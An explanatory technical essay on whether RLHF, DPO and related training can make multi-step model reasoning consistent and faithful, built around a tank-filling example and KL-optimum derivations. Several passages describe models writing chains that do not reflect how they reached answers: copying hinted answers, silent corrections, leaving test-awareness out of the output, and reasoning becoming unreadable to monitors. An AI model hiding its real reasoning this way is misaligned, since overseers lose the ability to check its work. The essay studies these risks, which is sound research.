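# Whether Preference-Based Training Can Make Multi-Step Model Reasoning Consistent and Traceable

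## Preference-based training and the properties of reasoning in question

Preference-based training methods adjust a language model using judgements, made by people or other models, about which of two responses is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how RLHF was used to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler related method, followed in 2023.

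Preference-based training methods have a reputation for changing a model's style more than its capabilities. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify tastes, with a smaller gain in capability, but rejects the view that it is merely cosmetic. Current models often write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and readers rely on that text to check the answer. Whether preference-based training makes the reasoning consistent or only makes the response more agreeable to read depends on what the training acts on.

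### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes in this way before its answer. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide the full text into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. Evaluators then split the trace into steps, often at sentence ends or blank lines. These splits are rough because models differ in how much they put on a line.

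Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the chain and $a$ for the answer. The probability of the full response is

$$\pi(c, a \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c).$$

The chain can help because the answer's tokens depend on $c$. But they also depend on $x$, and the procedure does not require the model to use the chain. The model may instead get the answer directly from the question or from something else in the prompt.

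Take a small problem. A 120-litre tank starts empty and fills at 10 litres a minute with the drain closed; how long does it take to fill? Suppose a model writes this chain:

1. The drain is closed, so no water leaves the tank.
2. Water enters at 10 litres a minute.
3. Subtracting the 2 litres a minute that go down the drain leaves 8 litres a minute.
4. The tank is therefore full after 12 minutes.

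The answer of 12 minutes is correct, but line 3 contradicts the model's assumption in line 1 that the drain is closed. Line 3 also conflicts with the answer, because a tank filling at 8 litres a minute would need 15 minutes.

Suppose the prompt also contains a stray note giving 12 as the answer. The model writes that the drain is closed, that 10 litres enter each minute and that 120 divided by 10 is 12. This reasoning has no errors, but the model copied its answer from the note and would have answered 20 if the note had given 20.

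### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with a model that has learned to answer questions by imitating written examples. The developers then collect comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

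Next, the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. It is normally a language model whose last layer now produces a score instead of a next token. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

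Only the gap between the scores matters. With equal scores the formula predicts an even split; a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the choices the judges in fact made become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this amounts to minimising

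$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs.

The formula reduces every reason for liking a response to one number. If a contractor prefers a clean chain to the self-contradicting tank chain, the record contains only that choice, not the fact that line 3 was the problem. The reward model has to learn from many such pairs to score contradictions lower, and it will do so only if judges penalise them often enough for the pattern to stand out from the effects of tone, length and layout.

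In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of text that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards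 odd text that scores highly but that no judge would like.

InstructGPT applies the penalty to each token but scores the response as a whole. Lambert explains that standard RLHF treats a response as a single action and rewards it once. The four lines about the tank and the answer would together receive one score.

DPO reaches for the same objective with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective's exact solution and used it to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

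$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the response $y$ has become since training began. The loss falls as $g$ increases for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on its parameters.

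The loss replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, so training no longer requires generating new responses. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference model. Preferences still apply to the whole response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a faulty line in a chosen response is included in the same sum as the sound lines.

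### What the reward looks at

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the individual steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, distinguishes the two by when the reward arrives. For a response with $K$ steps, an outcome reward is a single $R(x,y)$ at the end, and a process reward is a sum $\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$, where $R_k$ depends on the question and the text up to the end of step $k$. The contradictory tank chain and a clean solution both end in 12, so an outcome reward cannot separate them, but a process reward can give line 3 of the chain a low score.

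Whether it does so depends on what the step scores mean. In the standard design, human annotators or a stronger model mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the process reward model learns to predict those marks. Pan and colleagues distinguish these correctness labels from value labels, which estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step. Developers obtain value labels cheaply by having the model finish the solution many times and counting successes. The two labels can differ. If the model tends to write the correct answer, "12 minutes", whatever line 3 contains, line 3 gets a high value label even though it is wrong.

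Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The program extracts the answer, compares it with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for code, it runs tests instead. RLVR usually uses an outcome reward, but "outcome" refers to the part of the response being scored, while "verifiable" refers to the source of the score. Preferences can also apply to either steps or outcomes, since a judge can compare two candidate next steps or two complete solutions.

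Some training schemes are borderline cases of preference-based training. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes build preference pairs by checking answers, taking a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Training then uses a preference loss, but the pairs record only which answer was correct. A gain in reasoning from such pairs therefore gives little evidence of what models can learn from human preferences.

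A judge does not necessarily evaluate the chain of thought either. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the number and accuracy of the facts in its answer, and adds a bonus when a judging model prefers that answer to one from a reference model. The chain of thought has to appear between the right markers, but its content does not affect the reward, so this preference judgement would not distinguish between the two tank chains.

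### The properties of reasoning

"Good reasoning" covers several things that a single score tends to blur.

*Step validity* is whether a step follows from the question and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier found researchers using both a strict standard, which requires the earlier text to entail the step, and a lenient one, which requires only that the step not contradict the earlier text. Lee and Hockenmaier also treat agreement with the question as a separate criterion, groundedness. The strict standard, with the question counted among the premises, is more useful for the tank example, where line 3 fails because the question rules out any flow through the drain.

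*Consistency across steps* means that no step in a chain contradicts another step or the final answer. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in AI agents, defines contradictory reasoning as asserting a claim and its negation across steps or turns. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a contradiction between the chain and the answer a think–answer mismatch. Consistency does not require every step to be valid, because an unsupported step may contradict nothing. Valid steps can also conflict with each other. If a question describes the drain as both closed and leaking, a model can validly draw two conflicting steps from it.

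*Consistency across answers* means that a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. Suppose the model gives 12 minutes as the time to fill the tank and then, in a new conversation, is asked how much water the same tank holds after 6 minutes. At 10 litres a minute, the answer is 60 litres. If the model answers 48, it has wrongly included the drain, and its two answers contradict each other, although each chain may be consistent with itself. Answers can also be consistent with each other when a chain contradicts itself, since the self-contradicting chain above ends in an answer that fits with 60 litres. They can also be consistent and wrong, as when a model answers 15 minutes and 48 litres.

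*Assumption tracking* has three parts: stating what a conclusion depends on, keeping to it, and revising the conclusion when the assumption fails. A single chain of reasoning can show only the first two. Testing the third requires telling the model that the drain is in fact open and takes 2 litres a minute, then checking whether its answer changes from 12 to 15. A model can pass that test and still make a mistake in the division, so good tracking does not guarantee valid steps.

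*Legibility* is whether a reader can follow and check the chain. The faulty tank chain is fully legible, which is why its fault is easy to find. Lee and Hockenmaier describe the opposite case, where a line is deleted from a correct derivation. The next line still follows logically, but a number in it now appears without explanation. They classify this under "coherence", a word they use more narrowly than most, but for someone checking the answer it is a loss of legibility.

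*Faithfulness* means that the chain reflects what produced the answer. (Some researchers instead use the word for agreement between a text and its source.) *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters a model's reasoning and observes the effect on the answer, divides faithfulness into stance consistency and causal influence. Stance consistency means that the reasoning and the answer maintain the same position, and causal influence means that the reasoning affects the answer. Under this definition, a response can be faithful but incorrect, or correct but unfaithful. Silent corrections, in which the model writes one thing and answers as if it had written another, are an example of unfaithful responses that can be correct. The faulty tank chain looks like a silent correction. The hint case is worse for a reader because the text contains no sign of a problem.

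An answer is traceable when a reader can follow it back through the written steps (legibility) and those steps are the ones that produced it (faithfulness).

A few more versions of the tank solution show that the properties within a single response can occur in many different combinations. Faithfulness is stipulated for each case in the table because nobody can determine it from the text.

| Version of the solution | Steps valid | Steps and answer consistent | Assumption stated and kept | Legible | Faithful | Answer right |
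|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed drain, then 2 litres subtracted, answer 12 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flawless chain, answer copied from the hint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closed drain, then 2 litres subtracted, 120 ÷ 8, answer 15 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closed drain throughout, but 120 ÷ 10 worked out as 11, answer 11 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct steps leading to 12, answer given as 15 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
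| 120 ÷ 10 = 12, with no mention of the drain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct steps in a private shorthand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven versions give the right answer, so they would all get the same accuracy score. Of these four, only the self-contradicting chain has an invalid step.

### The claim in two forms

The claim under test is that preference-based training shapes the content of what a model writes but not its coherence. Coherence here broadly means reasoning that holds together, including step validity, both kinds of consistency, and assumption tracking. The same doubt applies to whether this training can make reasoning traceable.

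The strong form of the claim is that preference-based training *cannot* improve coherence, whatever the judges look at. According to *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), RLHF "operates on the output space, not on internal reasoning". The passage concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. RLHF can penalise a model for writing that it is being tested, but not for recognising it, and may therefore teach the model to leave this out of its output.

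The reward does measure only text, but the strong form does not follow from that. A chain of thought is itself text that a judge can read, and training on the reward changes the weights that do the internal computing. Pretraining also scores only text, and it plainly shapes what happens inside the model. But a judge who sees only the text cannot distinguish two computations that produce the same words. On a single prompt, the solution copied from the hint looks the same as an honest one; the difference appears only when someone changes the hint and compares the answers. The strong form is therefore more plausible for faithfulness than for properties such as consistency across steps, where failures are visible in the text.

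Other statements of the claim are less absolute than they first sound. Pan and colleagues call RLHF "ill-suited for the rigorous demands of reasoning", which include multi-step inference and internal consistency. But they also hold that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in how the algorithm is structured. If so, the problem is what the judges reward, and different judgements might fix it. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that preference data is especially limiting for reasoning, because habits that help across many problems often lose the comparison on any one of them. Checking whether the drain is really closed might prevent errors on a hundred problems about tanks, even though it just looks long-winded on this one. This is a reason to expect slow progress or none from ordinary comparisons, but it doesn't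 show that progress is impossible.

The weak form is that preference-based training does not improve coherence *unless the judgement covers the reasoning*. To cover the reasoning, the judge has to see it, and the verdict has to change when it is faulty. A contractor who reads all four lines about the tank but moves on after noticing that 12 is correct has not covered the reasoning, so the verdict could not teach a model to stop contradicting itself.

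A single well-controlled case in which preference-based training improved coherence would refute the strong form. That case would count against the weak form only if the judges had seen just the answers or had ignored the reasoning they were shown. The weak form does not imply that coherence will improve whenever judges assess the steps. Even if they examine every step carefully, the trained model may still drop its assumptions.

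## What the training objective predicts

The KL-penalised objective behind RLHF has an exact solution, a formula for the model that would score best on it. This formula makes the weak form of the claim precise. If the reward depends only on the answer, training changes how often the model gives each answer, but not the proportions of sound and faulty reasoning among responses with the same answer. Real training only partly meets the formula's assumptions, and the departures matter as much as the result.

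### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single question $x$ and let $y = (c, a)$ be a full response. For a distribution $\pi$ over responses, the RLHF objective written out as sums is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Because $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

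$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(c, a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(c, a \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

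In terms of $\pi^*$ the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this exact solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the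 evidence.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the answer, so that $r(x,c,a) = r(x,a)$. Among the responses that end in a given answer $a$, the probability of a particular chain is

$$\pi^*(c \mid x, a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c, a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c', a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, a).$$

The exponential factor is the same in every term, so it cancels. In Korbak's terms, once the answer is known, evidence about the answer alone gives no further information about the chain. The penalty strength $\beta$ also disappears, so weakening the penalty to let training go further does not help. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. They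 study the loss of variety in model outputs, but the same algebra applies to sound and faulty chains with equal reward.

### A worked example

Suppose that on some question the reference model writes a sound chain with the right answer 30% of the time, a faulty chain with the right answer 10% of the time, and a faulty chain with a wrong answer the remaining 60%. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the probabilities of the right answers are multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$, which gives weights of 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60. Dividing by their total of 3.56 gives new probabilities of 62%, 21% and 17%.

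The table adds two cases in which raters react to the chain. In one, the faulty chain that reaches the right answer gets 1.5 because it reads persuasively. In the other, the sound chain gets 1.5. The other rewards stay the same.

| Reward | Sound chain, right answer | Faulty chain, right answer | Faulty chain, wrong answer | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
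| 1 for any right answer | 62% | 21% | 17% | 75% |
| 1.5 for the persuasive faulty chain | 46% | 42% | 12% | 52% |
| 1.5 for the sound chain | 82% | 10% | 8% | 89% |

The answer-only reward doubles the share of responses with sound chains, but it also doubles the share with faulty chains that happen to reach the right answer. All the gain comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers, so even with $\beta$ close to zero, when almost no wrong answers remain, sound chains would make up only 75% of responses. An evaluator who only counted sound chains before and after training would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to reason better. To detect a change in the reasoning itself, the evaluator has to compare chains that end in the same answer.

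In the persuasive case, the model answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 83% under the answer-only reward, but nearly half of its right answers now rest on faulty reasoning. A mild rater bias is enough to cause this. A gap of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale means that a judge picks the persuasive chain over the sound one 62% of the time. The effect of this bias depends on the penalty strength $\beta$, because the odds of sound against faulty chains change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap would reduce the sound share of right answers to 2%. An equal bias towards the sound chain would raise it above 99%.

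The formula also has a consequence for faithfulness. Read for the answer given the chain, an answer-only reward produces

$$\pi^*(a \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Training makes the model more likely to give the right answer after any given chain, even a faulty one, provided that the reference model sometimes gave the right answer after that chain. In the example, faulty chains led to the right answer 14% of the time before training and 55% after. Some of that rise may come from the model choosing faulty chains whose errors happen to cancel. The rest would be silent corrections. If the reference model always copied its answer from the last line of the chain, training could change only which chains the model chooses and could not produce silent corrections.

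The penalty constrains the reasoning chains here, but the reward does not. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about plausible next words, proves that when a reward depends only on the answer, some of the models that maximise it write reasoning that is arbitrary, or even unrelated to the context.

### How far real training departs from the formula

Training stops before it reaches the optimum. The expression for $J$ implies that a model's score then falls short of the best score by exactly $\beta$ times the model's divergence from $\pi^*$; *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same identity for decisions made over many steps. In the example with an answer-only reward, the reference model scores 0.40 on the objective and the optimum scores 0.63. A trained model with the optimal rate of right answers, but sound reasoning behind 55%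 or 90% of them instead of 75%, would score less than 0.04 below the optimum. Because keeping the share at 75% raises the score only slightly, a run that stops early could end some distance above or below it.

The result therefore depends on the path of training. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analysed GRPO without a KL penalty. The objective then has the same value however probability is divided among correct answers. But a common correct solution appears more often in each batch, so it receives more total reinforcement and becomes more common still. In the paper's small test environment, which had three correct outputs, probability ended up concentrated on whichever one was most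 likely at the start.

Sampling noise is not essential to this effect. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied exact gradient ascent on a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$ they found

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j,$$

where $A$ is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Two right answers have the same $A$, so the more probable one gains. At the start of the worked example $A = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and sound chains gain on lucky faulty ones at a rate of $0.6 \times (0.30 - 0.10) = 0.12$. Training would therefore push the sound share above 75% for a while. But the drift favours common chains, not sound ones. On a question where the reference model usually reaches the right answer by a bad method, the bad method would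 gain.

Training need not collapse onto one outcome when the objective includes a penalty, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) built a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, and GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty they tried. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) helps reconcile these results. If training included every correct chain, each would gain in proportion to its starting probability, which would preserve the ratios between them. With limited samples, chains that were already likely are more likely to be reinforced at all.

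Some developers leave the penalty out, but a model that starts from the reference model and trains for a limited time still does not move far from it. For this reason, Nicolicioiu and colleagues defend the penalised objective as a reasonable description of such runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Early stopping can therefore replace the penalty as a limit on how far the model moves, but it does not guarantee that equally rewarded chains keep their ratios during training, which the corollary depends on.

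A bigger problem is that a language model uses the same parameters for every question, while the derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each question independently. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, offer direct evidence that training on some questions changes a model's answers to others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer. On problems they had never solved, the trained models produced fewer distinct answers than the base models did in the same number of attempts. An unsolved problem gives no learning signal of its own, so this change must have spread from training on the solved problems.

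Sharing can help sound reasoning. Read the percentages in the worked example as averages over many questions. Sound chains always give the right answer, while faulty chains do so one time in seven (10% out of 70%). Suppose the model cannot tell in advance on which questions a faulty method will happen to work, and training can change only how often it uses a sound method. The average reward is then 1 for sound chains and 1/7 for faulty ones, and the optimum is

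$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{0.3\, e^{1/0.5}}{0.3\, e^{1/0.5} + 0.7\, e^{(1/7)/0.5}} \approx 70\%.$$

The faulty chains still succeed one time in seven, so their right answers make up only about 4% of all responses. The share of right answers that come from sound chains rises from 75% to 94%, even though no one has inspected the chains. Theorists have proved, under various conditions, that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning. The corollary holds when training can reward a lucky chain on the same question where it was lucky. How far this is possible with real models is an empirical question that the algebra does not settle.

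RLHF also differs from the answer-only case because raters often see some of the reasoning. The labellers that Rafailov and colleagues describe compare whole completions, so the reward can depend on any working the model shows in its visible response. This may not hold when a model writes its reasoning in a separate section. The preference reward model in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), like Chen and colleagues' factuality reward, scores only the answer section.

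Training could increase the share of sound chains even if raters are inattentive. Suppose raters deduct 0.5 when they notice a fault, but notice it only half the time. If the reward model averages their verdicts, the effective gap is 0.25, and the share of sound chains in the example rises from 75% to 83%. But there is evidence that raters miss many errors, and a persuasive style may add more to a faulty chain's reward than the occasional deductions remove.

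### Contradictions between separate answers

Showing raters the whole chain still cannot make a model's answers consistent with each other. Suppose the two tank questions, about the filling time and the volume after 6 minutes, don't say whether the drain is open. Answers of 12 minutes and 60 litres fit a closed drain, while 15 minutes and 48 litres fit an open one. If the questions are asked in separate conversations, any of the four answers is acceptable as long as it states its assumption. The answers contradict each other only if the model gives 12 minutes and 48 litres, or 15 minutes and 60 litres.

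Scoring responses one at a time cannot rule out inconsistency between them. Let $s$ be the score for each answer. Preferring the pair (12, 60) to (12, 48) requires $s(60) > s(48)$, but preferring (15, 48) to (15, 60) requires $s(48) > s(60)$, so no choice of scores can produce both preferences. Even a perfect judge with unlimited time would face this problem, because the inconsistency is between two responses and the judge sees only one when scoring.

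Ordinary preference data also provides no information about whether answers to different prompts are consistent, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, so these comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to that prompt.

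Scores for single responses can still reduce contradictions indirectly, by favoring the same reading on every question. Suppose the model starts evenly split on both questions, so it contradicts itself half the time. If judges give a reward of 1 to the closed-drain answer on each question, with $\beta = 0.25$, each closed-drain answer becomes about 98% likely and contradictions fall to about 4%. If the judges score both readings equally, the rate stays at 50%.

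An experiment on multiple-choice tasks shows how much this indirect approach can achieve. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, studied models whose choices change when the options are reordered. On MT-Bench, where the model picks the better of two responses, Llama-3.1-8B made the same choice in both orders 25.2% of the time. Ordinary GRPO, which mainly rewarded correct choices and treated each ordering as a separate prompt, raised this to 80.6%. A version that also rewarded agreement between orderings, and compared scores across them, reached 88.0%. Ordinary GRPO therefore produced most of the improvement without rewarding consistency. However, its reward depended on every item having a correct choice, which the two versions of the tank question with an unspecified drain lack.

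A reward over sets of answers removes the obstacle by giving one score to the pair, for instance 1 when the answers are compatible and 0 when they conflict. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) defines such rewards for several responses to the same prompt, to encourage varied solutions, and explains why they do not reduce to ordinary scores for individual responses. Each response can always be given the average score of the sets it might belong to, but that average depends on what else the model tends to write, so it changes during training. In the tank case, the average score for "60 litres" is the probability that the model currently answers "12 minutes" to the other question.

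The evenly split model answers the two questions in separate conversations, so it cannot look up its first answer before giving the second. It can earn the reward reliably only by settling on one reading in advance. With a reward of 1 for a compatible pair and $\beta = 0.25$, the best model uses the same reading about 98% of the time on both questions, and contradictions fall to about 4%. Two models tie for best, one that assumes the drain is closed and one that assumes it is open, because the reward does not depend on which is true. With $\beta$ at 0.5 or above, the penalty would outweigh any gain from settling on one reading, and the evenly split model would not change.

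*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies a reward of this kind across different prompts. One prompt elicits a description of the model's behaviour, another elicits the behaviour itself, and the reward measures whether the description predicts the behaviour. In one test, models had learned to imitate flips of coins with different biases but could not state the biases well. On coins held out of the consistency training, the $R^2$ between stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as when the model was taught the true biases of the training coins directly. In another test, the model wrote rules for when it would refuse requests, and a separate auditing model used them to predict refusals. The auditor's success rate rose from 36% to 92%.

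These results show that training can shape how a model's answers relate to one another when the reward covers those relations. They concern self-descriptions, which is narrower than keeping to an assumption across a family of problems. A model can also easily make its answers agree in unhelpful ways, such as by giving the same vague answer to everything. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer for resembling the model's answers to paraphrases of the same question, so a consistently wrong model could also score well. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) pairs its consistency reward with one for informative answers and relies on the KL penalty to stop the model from drifting into generic responses.

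### Rewards on the answer and rewards on the chain

Judging the chain directly looks like the obvious remedy for faulty reasoning within a response. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts, $r_{\text{out}}(x,a)$ for the answer and $r_{\text{chain}}(x,c)$ for the chain. In the optimum the answer part cancels as before, leaving

$$\pi^*(c \mid x, a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, a)\, e^{r_{\text{chain}}(x,c)/\beta}.$$

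So the chain reward alone determines how the mix of chains that accompany a given answer changes. But $c$ is only text, so a model may learn to write chains that score well while arriving at its answers in some other way.

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) propose a framework for predicting when this will happen. They start from the same split between a reward on the output and a reward on the chain. The output reward acts on the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good answer, while the chain reward acts on the words in the chain. The prediction depends on whether words that score well on the chain reward can also describe the computation needed to score well on the output reward.

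The two rewards are *aligned* if writing a high-scoring chain makes the model do computation that also improves its answers. A reward for valid steps is an example, because a model that has to show correctly why the tank fills in 12 minutes is likely to get the 12 right. The rewards are *orthogonal* if some chain can both score well and describe the computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since "THE DRAIN IS CLOSED" is as informative as the same words in lower case. The rewards are *in conflict* if no high-scoring chain can describe the computation that the output reward requires. This would happen if a tank problem were too hard for the model, a stray note in the prompt gave the answer, and judges marked down any chain that mentioned the note. The model could then score well on both rewards only by using the note and leaving it out of the chain.

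Kaufmann and colleagues assume that current models begin with transparent chains, in which the important steps of a difficult problem appear in words. Their framework therefore predicts when training will damage that transparency. They consider only problems where the written chain carries a necessary part of the computation, and they do not assume that it reflects everything happening in the model.

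In one experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues had models follow a series of coin flips and give the final state. They classified rewards on the chain of thought as aligned with, orthogonal to or in conflict with the output reward, then trained models with each and measured how well a monitor could recognise reasoning about the coins. A length penalty conflicted with the task because the model still needed to track the flips but had less room to write them down. The model began abbreviating, and a reader could no longer tell unambiguously what it was reasoning about. Monitorability fell under the conflicting rewards but remained high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. The conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which Kaufmann and colleagues attribute to current models' strong tendency towards transparent reasoning.

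This is a real prediction because the classification came before the training, but coin tracking is an unusually clean case, since the experimenters know what information the chain has to carry. Preference judgements are messier because a rater's single verdict mixes a view of the answer with several views of the chain. A rater who penalises invalid steps supplies an aligned reward, and one who likes a confident tone probably supplies an orthogonal one. A preference for brevity does little harm on a tank problem that takes three lines, but on a problem that needs thirty it may teach the model to leave out the steps that a reader would have to check.

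## Whether raters and reward models notice faulty reasoning

Preference training can discourage contradictions only if contradictory reasoning chains tend to score lower than sound ones. To test whether they do, some researchers edit a solution or its question and measure how the reward changes, while others ask models and human experts to find errors in reasoning.

### What moves a reward model's score

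In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four open reward models on mathematics problems from five collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench). Two were Skywork process reward models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one scoring outcomes and one scoring steps. All four were trained on correctness labels rather than preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training.

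Xu and colleagues took 32 model-written solutions to each question, edited the input and recorded the absolute change in the reward. Some edits deleted the question, the first half of the steps, the second half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. Others kept the solution but replaced the question with one from another problem, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

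The rewards changed least when the question was deleted and most when all the steps were deleted. Deleting the second half of the steps often changed the rewards more than deleting the first half. Putting random numbers in the question had a larger effect than deleting the question, especially on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, in percent, across four of the collections.

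| What the reward model received | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
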